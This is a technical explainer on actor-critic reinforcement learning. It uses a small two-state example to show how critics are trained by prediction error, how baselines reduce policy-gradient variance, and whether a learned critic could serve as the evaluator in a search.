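# How actor-critic training rewards a critic that never selects actions

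## Actors, critics and the parts of a search

Actor-critic methods are algorithms in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by acting and receiving a numerical reward. They train an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which predicts how much reward will follow. The critic's predictions guide the actor's learning, but the critic does not choose any actions itself. The design dates from the early 1980s and remains common. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which is widely used to train game players, robots and language models, normally trains a critic of this kind.

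An agent trained this way learns to estimate how good its situation is, but does not use that estimate when it chooses actions. The critic might therefore be useful for more than training, for example in a planner that compares possible futures.

### States, returns and values

*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025), a book-length survey of the field, starts with a loop in which an agent receives an observation of its environment and picks an action. The environment then returns a reward and a new observation. In the simplest case, the observation reveals everything relevant about the environment's condition, which is then called the state. One run of the loop from start to finish is an episode.

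We can define the remaining terms using a small task. From the start state, the agent can go left to state A or right to state B. State A gives a reward of 20 or 0 with equal probability, and state B gives 18 or 0, also with equal probability. The first move gives no reward, and the episode ends after the reward from A or B.

The *policy* is the rule that gives each action's probability in each state. It is usually a neural network with many parameters, but here it has a single parameter, θ, and the probability of going left is sigmoid(θ) = 1/(1 + e^−θ). Training begins at θ = 0, where left and right each have probability 1/2.

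The *return* is the total reward from a given step to the end of the episode. Many algorithms discount it by multiplying a reward k steps ahead by γ^k, for some γ below 1, so that distant rewards count for less. The small task does not use discounting.

The *state value*, V, is the expected return from a state if the agent follows its current policy from there. A is worth 10 and B is worth 9, so the start state is worth 9.5. Changing the policy can change this value even if the environment stays the same. If the agent always went left, the start state would be worth 10.

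The *action value*, Q, is the expected return from taking a particular action and then following the current policy. In the start state, Q is 10 for left and 9 for right. Subtracting V from Q gives the *advantage*, which measures how much better an action is than the policy's average in that state. The advantage is +0.5 for left and −0.5 for right. The advantages in any state average to zero when weighted by the policy's action probabilities.

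The agent starts with none of these numbers. It observes only individual payoffs of 20, 18 or 0, and must use them to detect a difference of 1 between two averages.

### Learning from returns alone

It is possible to improve a policy without learning any values. The basic method is REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992. The agent plays an episode and then, for each action a that it took in a state s, adjusts the policy's parameters:

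θ ← θ + η · G · ∇ log π(a|s)

Here π(a|s) is the probability the policy gave the action, G is the return that followed, and η is a small step size. Moving the parameters along the gradient ∇ log π(a|s) makes that action more probable. So the rule raises the log-probability of every action taken, in proportion to the return that followed.

The logarithm comes from a short piece of algebra. The expected return is the sum, over all possible episodes, of each episode's probability times its return. Improving the policy requires the gradient of that sum, which contains gradients of probabilities, and an agent cannot estimate it in that form by playing. But the gradient of a probability p equals p · ∇ log p, and substituting this turns the sum into an average over episodes, which the agent can estimate by playing them.

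The substitution also lets the agent follow the policy gradient without knowing how its actions change the environment. An episode's probability is the product of the probabilities of the policy's choices and the environment's responses, so its logarithm is a sum of separate terms for each. The environment's terms do not depend on θ, so their gradient is zero.

In the small task, the gradient of the log-probability at θ = 0 is +0.5 for left and −0.5 for right. Four episodes are possible, all equally likely:

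| Episode | Return | Gradient of log-probability | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, A pays | 20 | +0.5 | +10 |
| Left, A does not pay | 0 | +0.5 | 0 |
| Right, B pays | 18 | −0.5 | −9 |
| Right, B does not pay | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |

The products average +0.25. This is correct because the expected return is 9 plus the probability of going left, and the slope of the sigmoid at zero is 0.25.

Individual episodes are a much worse guide than their average. When B gives a reward of 18, the update makes right more likely, although right is the worse choice. When A gives no reward, the agent learns nothing from having gone left. A small preference for left develops only over many episodes, because the +10s slightly outweigh the −9s. Murphy names this high variance as the method's main weakness. The usual remedy is to learn a value function as well and subtract its prediction from the return as a baseline.

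### One actor-critic update

An actor-critic method adds a second learned function, the critic, which has its own weights w and predicts V from a state. The simplest modern version is advantage actor-critic, or A2C. Suppose its critic predicts 9.5 for the start state, 10 for A and 9 for B, and both step sizes are 0.1. One update then runs as follows.

1. The agent samples an action from the policy. It happens to be left.
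2. The environment returns a reward of 0 and the next state, A.
3. The algorithm computes the TD error (TD for "temporal difference"): the reward, plus the predicted value of the next state, minus the predicted value of the present one. That is 0 + 10 − 9.5 = +0.5.
4. The critic's prediction for the start state moves a little in the direction of the error, from 9.5 to 9.55.
5. The actor's parameter moves by step size times TD error times log-probability gradient, 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.025. The probability of going left rises to about 0.506.

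The TD error is the critic's prediction error, and the actor uses it as an estimate of the advantage. This works because the reward plus the value of the next state averages out to Q, and subtracting V from Q leaves the advantage, but only as far as the critic is accurate. Murphy's pseudocode computes the TD error once, before updating either component, and uses it for both updates. Implementations that collect a batch of episodes often fit the critic to the batch first, then compute the advantages from its updated predictions.

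Suppose the last step of the episode, from state A, gives a reward of 20. There is no next state to add value, so the TD error is 20 − 10 = +10, and the critic's prediction for A rises to 11. The actor does not change, because A has only one available action, which has probability 1 whatever θ is. In this version of the algorithm, the reward of 20 affects the choice between left and right only on later visits, through the higher prediction for A. Using a prediction in place of the rewards that actually followed is called bootstrapping.

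The critic's weights are used only in steps 3 and 4, after the agent has acted. Replacing the critic's output with random numbers just before step 1 would not change the probability that the agent goes left. It would make the advantage meaningless, so step 5 would push θ in a random direction and affect later behavior. Once training is over, there is no step 5, so deleting the critic doesn't change the agent's actions.

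The actor's update treats the TD error as a constant. When the actor and critic share a network, Murphy enforces this with a "stop-gradient" operator. The policy objective can then raise or lower the probability of an action, but its gradient does not flow through the advantage estimate to change the critic's prediction.

### When learned values do choose

In Q-learning, the agent has no separate policy to train. It learns an estimate of Q for every action and takes the action with the highest estimate, apart from occasional random moves to explore. With estimates of 10 for left and 9 for right, it goes left unless it is exploring. If a run of bad luck at A lowered the estimate for left to 8, the agent would immediately switch to right and keep preferring it until exploratory moves corrected the estimate. In an actor-critic system, the same bad luck would lower the critic's prediction for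 A, and the policy would shift toward right over several updates.

Q-learning must find the maximum of Q over all actions at every step, which is difficult when the action is continuous, such as a steering angle. It can also diverge when a neural network approximates Q. Policy-gradient methods don't need the maximum, and for many common kinds of policy they provably converge to a local optimum, though often slowly.

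The distinction depends on whether learned values pick the action, regardless of which values the system learns. For instance, soft actor-critic trains a critic that predicts Q, so the critic could in principle rank the available actions, but a separate policy produces the action.

A critic that predicts only V cannot select actions by itself. Murphy notes that it is not clear how to derive a policy from a state-value function alone. In the start state, such a critic outputs 9.5, which does not show whether to go left or right. An agent could choose by comparing the critic's predictions for A and B, but only if it knew which action leads to which state.

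### The pole-balancing system of 1983

The division of labor between actor and critic goes back to a problem in control. In *Neuronlike adaptive elements that can solve difficult learning control problems*, Barto, Sutton and Anderson (1983) had a learning system balance a pole on a movable cart by applying forces to the cart's base. According to *Sequential Decision Problems and Neural Networks*, by Barto, Sutton and Watkins, the only training information was a failure signal, which came when the pole fell past a critical angle or the cart hit the end of its track. The push that caused the failure might have come many steps earlier, with good pushes in between.

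The system had two parts. The "associative search element" held the policy and adjusted it. The "adaptive critic element" used the failure signal to learn a moment-to-moment evaluation, so the search element could learn at every step instead of only after a fall. The critic's learning rule had a forerunner in Arthur Samuel's checkers program of 1959, the earliest use of such a rule that Barto, Sutton and Watkins knew of. The design is now called actor-critic, the name its inventors used in their later retrospective on the 1983 work, *Looking Back on the Actor-Critic Architecture*.

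Barto (1995), in *Adaptive Critics and the Basal Ganglia*, explained the idea to neuroscientists, whose recordings of dopamine neurons looked remarkably like the output of an adaptive critic. He borrowed a distinction from the control theorist Paul Werbos. A tactical objective counts only the immediate consequences of an action, while a strategic one also counts the later consequences. With a good critic, the actor can follow the simple tactical rule of reinforcing whatever scores well right now, and the result is strategic, because the score already contains a prediction of what comes later. On this view reinforcement learning has two halves: improving behavior by means of the available feedback, and improving the feedback. (Barto's critic also had a fixed part, which supplied the reward itself. Murphy, like most later writers, keeps the word for the learned part.)

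In 1983, the actor had "search" in its name, and the word meant trial and error in the world. The system tried each candidate action by actually pushing a real or simulated cart. It had no way to find out what a push would do without making it, and it did not need one because it could observe how the cart responded.

### Three parts that need each other

From here on, "search" means generating several possible futures, scoring them and picking the best before the agent acts. "Planning" means the same thing. Search needs three parts: a world model that predicts which state each action will lead to, an evaluator that scores those states, and a selection mechanism that compares the scores and outputs the action that leads to the best state. In the start state of the small task, the world model would predict that left leads to A and right leads to B, the evaluator would score A at 10 and B at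 9, and the selection mechanism would output left.

Barto describes ordinary reinforcement learning in similar terms, as a generate-and-test procedure in which the system tries alternatives, compares their evaluations, and needs "some kind of selection mechanism" to guide behavior toward the better ones. In actor-critic training, the environment takes the place of the model, one real action at a time, and selection happens gradually as the policy changes over thousands of updates. A searching agent would have to complete the whole cycle internally, within a single decision.

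Engineers who want an agent that searches can build the three parts and connect them. It is much less obvious how *learned search* could arise, meaning search inside a network that nobody programmed to search and whose training depends only on its results. A world model alone predicts that left leads to A and right to B, but gives no reason to prefer A. An evaluator alone gives the start state a score of 9.5, and its scores for A and B aren't connected to any action. A selection mechanism alone has no predictions or scores to compare. Even two parts do little without the third. For example, a network could predict both outcomes and score them correctly, yet act exactly as before if nothing used the comparison to choose an action.

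It is unclear how gradient-based training could build any one of the three parts of a search before the others, since each seems useless without the other two. Training changes the weights in whatever direction improves the objective from the network's current state, and a part that will help only once two others exist provides no such direction. All three could appear together by accident, but this is unlikely in a large network. Otherwise, one part has to develop first, and persist, for a reason unrelated to search. The critic is an obvious candidate because it has its own training objective. But it learns to predict the returns of one particular policy in the states that policy visits, and a search would need scores for futures that the policy might never have chosen.

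## What trains the critic: prediction error, not reward

The critic's training objective is a regression loss. For a state s, the algorithm compares the critic's prediction V_w(s) with a target y:

L(w) = ½ (y − V_w(s))²

Moving down the gradient of this loss gives the update

w ← w + β · (y − V_w(s)) · ∇V_w(s)

where β is the critic's step size. A prediction below the target goes up, a prediction above it goes down, and larger errors cause larger corrections.

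The critic's two basic targets are the observed return G and the TD target, r + γV_w(s′). The return is available only when the episode ends. *Policy Gradient Methods*, a draft textbook chapter, calls it the natural partner for REINFORCE, which also learns from complete returns. The TD target adds the reward for one step to the critic's own discounted prediction for the next state s′. Many systems blend the two. If the agent goes left from the start state of the small task, the return is 20 or 0, while the TD target is 10, the prediction for A. The TD target varies much less, but it is only as accurate as that prediction. If every prediction began at zero, the start state's TD target would stay at zero until the critic had learned something about A or B.

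With either target, the average squared error is smallest when the critic predicts the average of the targets, so it ends up predicting an expected return. At A, the payoff is 20 or 0, so a prediction of 10 is wrong by 10 in every episode. It is still the best available prediction because the upward and downward corrections cancel.

### Where the gradients stop

The TD target depends on the critic's weights, because V_w(s′) comes from the same network as V_w(s). The usual update still treats the target as a constant and differentiates only the prediction for the current state, so researchers call it a semi-gradient method.

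In the earlier example, the update raised the start state's prediction to 9.55 and left A's at 10. The full gradient would also have lowered A's prediction to 9.95, because closing the gap from either side reduces the loss. But A's prediction was already correct, and A is one step closer to the actual reward. Stopping the gradient makes the earlier prediction move toward the later one, not the reverse.

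The policy objective uses a stop-gradient to treat the TD error as a constant. With separate networks, the critic's loss therefore updates only the critic's weights w, through V_w(s), and the policy objective updates only the actor's weights θ, through log π(a|s). If the networks share layers, both objectives update the shared weights.

*A Finite-Time Analysis of Two Time-Scale Actor-Critic Methods* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) studies a version in which the critic is a weighted sum of fixed features. The critic and the actor both use the same TD error, δ, in their updates. Values of +5 and −5 are equally large errors for the critic, but +5 makes the actor more likely to repeat the action and −5 makes it less likely.

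### An accurate critic of a bad policy

The critic's loss does not favor high reward. Suppose one agent always goes left and another always goes right, and each has a critic that predicts its average return exactly. The loss is half the squared error. The first agent earns 20 or 0 and its critic predicts 10, so every error is 10 and the loss is 50. The second earns 18 or 0 and its critic predicts 9, so every error is 9 and the loss is 40.5. The second agent has the worse policy, but its critic has the lower loss because the agent's returns vary less. Subtracting 100 from every payoff would leave both losses unchanged once the critics' predictions had adjusted.

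In tasks that never end, the critic's values can exclude the overall level of reward entirely. In the case Wu and colleagues analyze, the TD error subtracts a running estimate of the average reward per step, so a state's value measures how much more reward than average the policy collects from there. Under their definition, values average to zero over the states a policy visits, however good or bad the policy is.

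Suppose the critic had the same objective as the actor, and each update raised its prediction for the state the actor had just reached. With a separate stored prediction for each state and a step of 0.1, every visit to A would add 0.1 to A's value. After 1,000 episodes split evenly between left and right, A would be at 60 and B at 59, and both would keep rising. With 400 visits to A and 600 to B, A would be at 50 and B at 69, so the actor would learn to prefer right merely because it had gone right more often. The payoffs of 20, 18 and 0 would have no influence on these numbers, because the critic's weights do not affect the payoff and it therefore contributes nothing to the gradient.

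A milder version of this could result from a programming mistake. The policy objective for one step is δ · log π(a|s), and the logarithm of a probability below 1 is negative, so lowering δ increases the objective. If a programmer forgot the stop-gradient, gradient ascent on this objective would also train the critic, lowering δ by raising V_w(s). At θ = 0 in the small task, with the TD target held fixed, the start state's prediction would keep rising indefinitely, by about 0.07 per update. Keeping the regression loss as well, with equal weight, would stop the rise at about 10.19, which is still above the true value of 9.5.

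### What "rewarding" the critic can mean

When people say that actor-critic training rewards an accurate critic, "rewards" can refer to three different things. Literally, prediction error adjusts the critic's weights, and the adjustments shrink as the critic becomes more accurate. More loosely, an accurate critic helps the actor learn, so the agent collects more reward. Designers also keep critics in their algorithms because training tends to go better with them, and this choice between whole algorithms determines whether a critic exists at all.

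Of these, only prediction error changes the critic's weights. The critic's usefulness to the actor does not, and a critic with lower error can be less useful. Suppose A is worth 10 and B is worth 9. One critic values them at 12 and 11, and another at 10 and 11. If the agent visits both states equally often, the second critic has the lower loss, but it would teach the actor to go right, while the first would teach it to go left, which is correct. A planner comparing A with B would make the same mistake with the second critic. Choosing correctly between states depends on how the errors differ from one state to another, which the loss does not measure directly.

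### Keeping up with a changing policy

The value the critic must predict changes as the actor learns. If the probability of going left rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the value of the start state rises from 9.5 to 9.9. A critic that still predicts 9.5 then gives left an advantage of +0.5 when the true advantage is +0.1, and gives right −0.5 when the true advantage is −0.9.

One remedy is to keep the actor fixed and train the critic for many steps before each policy update. Chen and Zhao (2022) call this the double-loop approach in *Finite-Time Analysis of Single-Timescale Actor-Critic*. They say practitioners rarely use it because it takes many samples to evaluate a policy that the next update will replace.

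The two-timescale approach updates both components at every step but gives the actor a smaller step size. In the classical analysis, the ratio of the critic's step size to the actor's grows without limit. The policy then changes so slowly that it is nearly fixed relative to the critic, and the actor learns from estimates that have nearly converged. In 2000, Vijay Konda and John Tsitsiklis used this separation of timescales to prove that actor-critic training converges.

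Wu and colleagues measured success by the squared length of the policy gradient, which is zero when no small change to the policy would help. They showed that the number of samples the algorithm needs to bring this down to ε grows roughly as ε^−2.5. Chen and Zhao later improved the bound to about ε^−2. Making ε ten times smaller multiplies the first bound by about 316 and the second by about 100. Chen and Zhao's result uses a fixed ratio of step sizes, so the critic does not have to become infinitely faster than the actor, but the actor's step must be small enough relative to the critic's.

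These guarantees are limited, because a gradient near zero does not mean the policy is the best one available. Both proofs also assume a critic that is linear in fixed features, so they do not directly cover the deep networks in common use.

They also require the policy to keep exploring. Chen and Zhao point out that without enough exploration, the equation for the critic's final weights may have no solution, in which case the critic will not converge. Even when it converges, its accuracy varies from state to state. Wu and colleagues measure the critic's remaining error by weighting each state by how often the current policy visits it. If the agent almost always goes left, a large error at B adds little to this measure, though a search would need B's value too.

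### A critic that matches the actor

Since the critic is only approximate, it would normally push the actor in a slightly wrong direction. In 2000 Richard Sutton, David McAllester, Satinder Singh and Yishay Mansour identified a case in which an approximate critic introduces no error into the policy gradient. Their result is known as the compatible function approximation theorem. The critic in question estimates action values, and its form comes from the actor:

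f_w(s, a) = w · ∇ log π(a|s)

The theorem requires w to minimize the average squared difference between f_w and Q, over the states and actions that arise under the current policy. At that minimum, the remaining error is uncorrelated with the critic's features:

E[(Q − f_w) · ∇ log π] = 0

Rearranging shows that f_w and Q give the same average when multiplied by ∇ log π. That average is the policy gradient, so the actor can use f_w in place of Q without changing the expected update.

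In the small task at θ = 0, the critic's feature is +0.5 for left and −0.5 for right. The true action values are 10 and 9, and the best fit is w = 1, so the critic outputs +0.5 and −0.5. Both outputs are 9.5 too low as predictions of Q, but they still produce a gradient of 0.25, the correct value from the table of four episodes.

This critic would be useless for a search because its outputs cannot show that one state is better than another. They average to zero in every state when weighted by the policy's probabilities. At A and B the agent has only one possible action, so ∇ log π is zero and the critic outputs 0 for both. Konda and Tsitsiklis built on the same idea: the critic needs to learn only the part of Q that affects the actor's gradient, and the actor's design determines which part that is.

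The critics in A2C and PPO usually predict V and do not have this special form. Wu and colleagues' proof does not require the form. Without it, the gradient is not guaranteed to be exact, but the critic still predicts how good a state is.

### Can an agent learn without values?

Some researchers who study animal and human learning see policy gradients as a way to do without values. Most models in their field assume that a decision-maker learns a value for each action and chooses by comparing those values. In *Value-free reinforcement learning*, Bennett, Niv and Langdon (2021) proposed policy-gradient models as a simpler alternative, in which behavior improves "without the intermediate step of value-learning."

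Hayden and Niv (2021) made a related argument about a different kind of value in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*. They doubt that the brain routinely values each item on a single common scale. Such a value is closer to the reward for one outcome than to a forecast of all future reward. They count actor-critic learning among the alternatives, even though its critic learns state values, because neither component holds a value for each option. Suppose four actions yield 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. A trained actor may give them weights of 0, 0, 1 and 0. Those weights are enough to choose a best action, but they don't show that the fourth action is as good as the third, or that the second is better than the first.

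Evidence from the striatum, a deep brain region that receives much of the brain's dopamine, has not settled the question. In 2011 Jian Li and Nathaniel Daw let people choose between two options and then showed them both outcomes. As Hayden and Niv describe the results, the brain signals fitted a learner that moved its preferences for the two options in opposite directions, as a policy update does. Coddington and colleagues (2023) found in *Mesolimbic dopamine adapts the rate of learning from action* that a model related to REINFORCE fitted the behavior of nine mice better than a value-learning model with equally many free parameters. But *Distinct prediction errors in mesostriatal circuits of the human brain*, a 2017 imaging study, reported prediction errors for both state values and action values. If the brain has a critic, its location is also uncertain. *Prefrontal modulation of striatal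 engagement*, a 2026 review, describes rival proposals that place it in the nucleus accumbens or in patches of the striatum called striosomes. For *VTA dopamine neuron activity produces spatially organized value representations*, Pan-Vazquez, Zimmerman and colleagues (2025) recorded 5,109 striatal neurons in mice that worked for direct stimulation of their dopamine neurons, and found that state-value signals were least common in the nucleus accumbens. They could not tell from the mice's choices whether the animals used Q-learning, REINFORCE or actor-critic learning, but the task was not designed to separate these. Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025) reported in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal* a dopamine signal that reinforces repeated actions regardless of reward, but it could not support reward-guided learning by itself.

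In *Is there Value in Reinforcement Learning?*, Fox and Loewenstein (2025) object on mathematical grounds to calling policy-gradient methods "value-free". They argue that these methods need values to learn, though not to act. The exact policy gradient contains Q, and REINFORCE replaces Q with the return, which is a single-sample estimate of it. They call this estimate "volatile" because the agent does not keep it from one episode to the next.

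Replacing the return with the immediate reward would not remove the need for values. In the small task, the first move always earns zero, so an agent that learned only from immediate rewards would never learn to prefer left. The replacement does work in bandit problems, where each choice is rewarded immediately and has no later consequences. Fox and Loewenstein suspect that the popularity of bandit tasks in behavioral experiments has made policy gradients look more value-free than they are. They add that Q-learning also has a volatile component, its policy, which the agent derives from the values whenever it acts.

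*The case for value as a common currency in decision-making*, a 2026 reply to Hayden and Niv, similarly argues that an episode's total reward, or return, already serves as a common scale of value because it determines the size and direction of each policy update.

This seems right about learning, but the agent can measure a return only after the rewards have arrived, so REINFORCE cannot use it to assess what has not happened yet. A critic stores what it has learned in its weights and can predict the return from a state before the agent has seen what follows. A search needs an evaluator that can do this, and REINFORCE on its own does not train one.

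## The critic as a baseline: less noise in the policy update

The simplest way to use a critic is to keep REINFORCE's observed return and subtract the critic's prediction from it:

θ ← θ + η · (G − b(s)) · ∇ log π(a|s)

Here b(s) is the baseline, the critic's prediction for the state in which the agent chose action a. The actor now responds to how far the return was above or below the prediction. G is still the full return, so the prediction does not replace any of the rewards. *Shrinking the Variance* (2025) traces the idea to Williams's 1992 paper, which introduced REINFORCE. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that statisticians call this technique a control variate. They subtract from a noisy estimate a quantity that varies with it and has a known average, so that part of the noise cancels.

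### Why the average update stays the same

In a given state s, the baseline changes the average update by the average of b(s) · ∇ log π(a|s) over the policy's actions. That average is zero:

Σ_a π(a|s) · b(s) · ∇ log π(a|s)
= b(s) · Σ_a ∇π(a|s)
= b(s) · ∇ Σ_a π(a|s)
= b(s) · ∇1 = 0

The second line uses the identity p · ∇ log p = ∇p and moves b(s) outside the sum because it is the same for every action. The third line swaps the sum and the gradient. The probabilities add up to 1 whatever the policy's parameters are, so the gradient of their sum is zero. Making one action more likely must make others less likely by the same total amount, so the changes still sum to zero when they are all multiplied by b(s).

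This argument doesn't depend on the accuracy of b(s), which could be the true value of the state, a poor guess or a constant. *Variance Reduction for Score Functions Using Optimal Baselines* (Keane and Gao, 2022) notes that the baseline can also depend on earlier events in the episode, because those happened before the agent chose its action.

In the small task, with left and right equally likely, three baselines give these updates:

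| Episode | No baseline | Baseline 5 | Baseline 9.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, A pays 20 | +10 | +7.5 | +5.25 |
| Left, A pays 0 | 0 | −2.5 | −4.75 |
| Right, B pays 18 | −9 | −6.5 | −4.25 |
| Right, B pays 0 | 0 | +2.5 | +4.75 |
| Average | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Variance | 45.19 | 27.69 | 22.63 |

The higher the variance, the more episodes the agent must average before each update to estimate the gradient accurately. Suppose the target is a standard error of 0.125, half the size of the gradient. Reaching it takes about 2,890 episodes without a baseline, 1,770 with a baseline of 5 and 1,450 with the correct baseline of 9.5. Although a baseline of 5 is too low by almost half, it achieves more than three quarters of the reduction in episodes that the correct baseline does.

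A wrong baseline can make the policy update much noisier, but it doesn't change the average update. A baseline of 100 would raise the variance to about 2,070, far higher than with no baseline, while the average update would still be 0.25.

The proof assumes that the current policy chose the actions. PPO makes several updates from each batch of episodes, so after the first update the actions come from a slightly older policy. The usual correction multiplies each sample by an importance ratio, which is the action's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the older one. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (Han and Hu, 2026) shows that a baseline still cancels out under this correction, but generally not if the algorithm clips the ratio to keep it near 1.

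Without a baseline, clipping the ratios can reverse the direction of the average update. Suppose the batch came from the 50/50 policy, and the current policy goes left with probability 0.7. The ratios are 1.4 for left and 0.6 for right, and the average update is 0.21 with or without a baseline. If the algorithm clips the ratios to the range 0.8 to 1.2, the average update without a baseline becomes −0.72, which pushes the policy toward the worse action. With a baseline of 9.5, it is +0.23.

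In Keane and Gao's pseudocode, PPO ignores a sample if its ratio has already passed the limit in the direction the advantage favors. The baseline affects the sign of the advantage estimate, so it affects which samples PPO ignores.

### Baselines that depend on the action

A baseline b(s, a) that differs between actions cannot move outside the sum. Subtracting it changes the average update by

Σ_a b(s, a) · ∇π(a|s)

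which is usually not zero. Suppose the baseline is Q itself, 10 for left and 9 for right. The gradients of the two probabilities are +0.25 and −0.25, so the sum is 2.5 − 2.25 = 0.25, which is the entire policy gradient. After the subtraction, the average update is zero and the agent never learns to prefer left.

An algorithm can correct for this by adding the sum back as a separate term. It can compute the sum exactly when there are only a few actions, but needs an approximation or a second low-noise estimate when actions are continuous. Several papers from 2017 and 2018 reported that such learned baselines reduced variance substantially and made learning faster.

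Tucker, Bhupatiraju and colleagues (2018), in *The Mirage of Action-Dependent Baselines in Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how much such a baseline could reduce the variance of the gradient estimate. They split this variance into three parts, due to the states the agent visits, the action it picks in each state, and what happens afterward. A baseline affects only the part due to the action.

Without a baseline, the choice of action contributes 22.56 to the variance in the small task, and the random payoff contributes 22.63. States contribute nothing, since the only real choice is always in the start state. A baseline of 9.5 removes all 22.56, so an action-dependent baseline would remove nothing more.

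Tucker and colleagues found something similar in a simulated task of moving a point mass, where they could calculate the variances almost exactly. Without a baseline, the choice of action was by far the largest source of noise. Using V as the baseline cut that noise to well below the noise from later events, so an action-dependent baseline could have reduced the total noise only slightly more.

They also measured the three parts while training Humanoid, a simulated walking body. With full returns, later events again caused most of the noise. When the algorithm used GAE, which replaces part of the return with the critic's forecasts, that noise shrank, and a perfect action-dependent baseline would have reduced the total further. But learned action-dependent baselines left about as much noise as learned state-dependent ones, and both left much more than exact baselines.

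To explain the earlier successes, Tucker and colleagues read the published code for three of the methods and found that it departed from the unbiased algorithms in the papers. These departures added some bias but reduced variance, and they were crucial to the reported gains. Many of the benchmark tasks end after a fixed number of steps, which most value networks ignored. Accounting for this limit made the state-value network more accurate and improved performance more than action-dependent baselines did.

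### The baseline with the least noise

The average update does not depend on the baseline, so minimizing its variance means minimizing its average squared length:

E[(G − b)² · ‖∇ log π(a|s)‖²]

This is a quadratic in b, and setting its derivative to zero gives

b*(s) = E[G · ‖∇ log π(a|s)‖²] / E[‖∇ log π(a|s)‖²]

Evan Greensmith, Peter Bartlett and Jonathan Baxter published a result of this form in a 2004 study of variance reduction for policy gradients. The best baseline is an average return that gives each action extra weight according to its squared gradient. *KL for a KL* (2026) repeats the derivation and calls this baseline a weighted form of the value function.

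The relationship to V is exact:

V(s) = b*(s) − Cov(G, ‖∇ log π‖²) / E[‖∇ log π‖²]

V and b* are equal when returns and squared gradients are uncorrelated. Keane and Gao note that this holds whenever every action available in the state has the same squared gradient. At θ = 0 in the small task, both squared gradients are 0.25, so V = b* = 9.5.

The value of a state and the baseline that minimizes variance differ once the policy prefers one action. When the agent goes left with probability 0.9, the squared gradient is 0.01 for left and 0.81 for right. The value of the start state is 9.9, but the best baseline is 9.1, which is closer to the value of going right, the action the agent seldom takes. Researchers often omit this distinction. For example, *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) states that V minimizes the variance, without giving any conditions.

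In this case the shorthand does little harm. The variance is 7.46 with the best baseline, 7.52 with V and 14.91 with none. But Keane and Gao constructed a game in which the gap can be as large as one likes. A gambler flips the same biased coin twice and wins $1 for two tails, $2 for two heads or $4 for one of each. With the best state-dependent baseline, every outcome produces exactly the same update, so the variance is zero. With V it is not zero, and larger prizes increase it without limit. (When an update combines several steps of an episode, as it does here, the best baseline also has to account for correlations between those steps, so Keane and Gao's general formula is more complicated than the one above.)

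Language models may be another exception. Han and Hu point out that the squared gradient grows with response length, which tends to correlate with reward. The average reward, which GRPO-style methods use as a baseline instead of a critic, may therefore be far from the best choice. *On-Policy RL with Optimal Reward Baseline* (2025) derives b* for this setting.

Keane and Gao also tested whether the optimal baseline helps PPO in practice. They trained four versions of the algorithm 50 times each on two standard simulations, a two-legged walker and a lunar lander. One version was standard PPO with its value network, two added an approximation of the optimal baseline, and the fourth had an extra baseline network as a control. On the walker, all four learned equally well with similar variance. On the lander, standard PPO learned slightly faster than the version with a state-dependent optimal baseline,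 although their variances were very similar.

One reason is that b* is harder to learn than V. In a second experiment, Keane and Gao froze 12 policies from different stages of training on each task and fitted every baseline to 100,000 steps of experience. In theory, b* should have been at least as good as V for REINFORCE, but the fitted b* had significantly higher variance than the fitted V. The ordinary critic is a reasonable choice because it is easier to train and, at least on tasks like these, nearly as good even in principle.

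The difference between V and b* matters for search. A network trained to output b* would improve the actor's updates slightly more than V does, but it would output 9.1 for the start state, where the agent can expect a return of 9.9. A baseline doesn't have to predict returns, but critics are useful as forecasts because designers train them to do so.

### How well learned critics did the job

The small task assumes the critic's estimates are correct. *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) examined what critics had learned in PPO and its predecessor, trust region policy optimization (TRPO). The agents controlled simulated robots. The networks were small even for the time, with two hidden layers of 64 units, and each update used about 2,000 steps of experience.

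The critics fitted their training targets well, including on states held out from training. But those targets depended partly on the critics' earlier predictions. The critics' predictions were off by about 50% when compared with the returns the agents later collected.

To test how the baseline affects gradient estimates, Ilyas and colleagues estimated the policy gradient repeatedly from the same policy and measured how closely the estimates agreed in direction. They compared three baselines on two robots, Walker2d and Hopper: the agent's own critic, a "true" value function fitted to five million steps from the current policy, and zero. The true value function made the estimates agree much more closely than the critic did. The critic did better than zero, but the difference looked small with 2,000 steps of experience.

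The baseline improved the gradient estimates only slightly, yet agents trained without one ended up with almost ten times less reward. Small improvements may add up over many updates, but Ilyas and colleagues also asked whether the value network does anything besides reduce variance.

Marchesini and Amato (2023), in *Improving Deep Policy Gradients with Value Function Search*, tested a way to make the critic more accurate. At intervals during training, their method copied the critic, added random noise to the copies' weights and kept whichever version had the lowest prediction error on recent data. They ran each method 25 times on simulated robots. The more accurate critics gave gradients that were less noisy and closer to the true gradient, and the agents earned more reward. This is good evidence that accuracy matters, but not that it matters through the baseline alone, because in two of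 the three algorithms they tested, DDPG and TD3, the actor learns directly from the gradient of the critic's output.

Keane and Gao made a cleaner comparison by measuring REINFORCE alone, REINFORCE with a value baseline, and GAE on frozen policies. The difference between the first two shows the effect of the baseline, and the difference between the last two shows the effect of bootstrapping. Bootstrapping removed far more variance than the baseline did, but unlike a baseline, it introduces bias when the critic is wrong.

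We can't tell from an average error of 50% whether a planner could use these critics, because that depends on how the errors differ between states. These differences don't matter for a baseline, because the actor never compares the baselines of two states. When the actor learns from full returns, wrong predictions for A and B don't affect the choice between left and right.

### Equal variance, different outcomes

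If baselines help only by reducing variance, two baselines that give the same variance should work equally well. The variance is quadratic in the baseline, so baselines equally far above and below the minimizer b* give the same variance. In the small task at θ = 0, b* is 9.5, so baselines of 0 and 19 both give a variance of 45.19.

The updates are very different, though. With a baseline of 0, a rewarded episode makes the action just taken more likely, whichever action it was, and an unrewarded episode leaves the policy unchanged. With a baseline of 19, a rewarded episode hardly changes the policy, and an unrewarded one pushes it strongly away from the action just taken. A low baseline therefore tends to make the agent repeat its actions, while a high one makes it try others.

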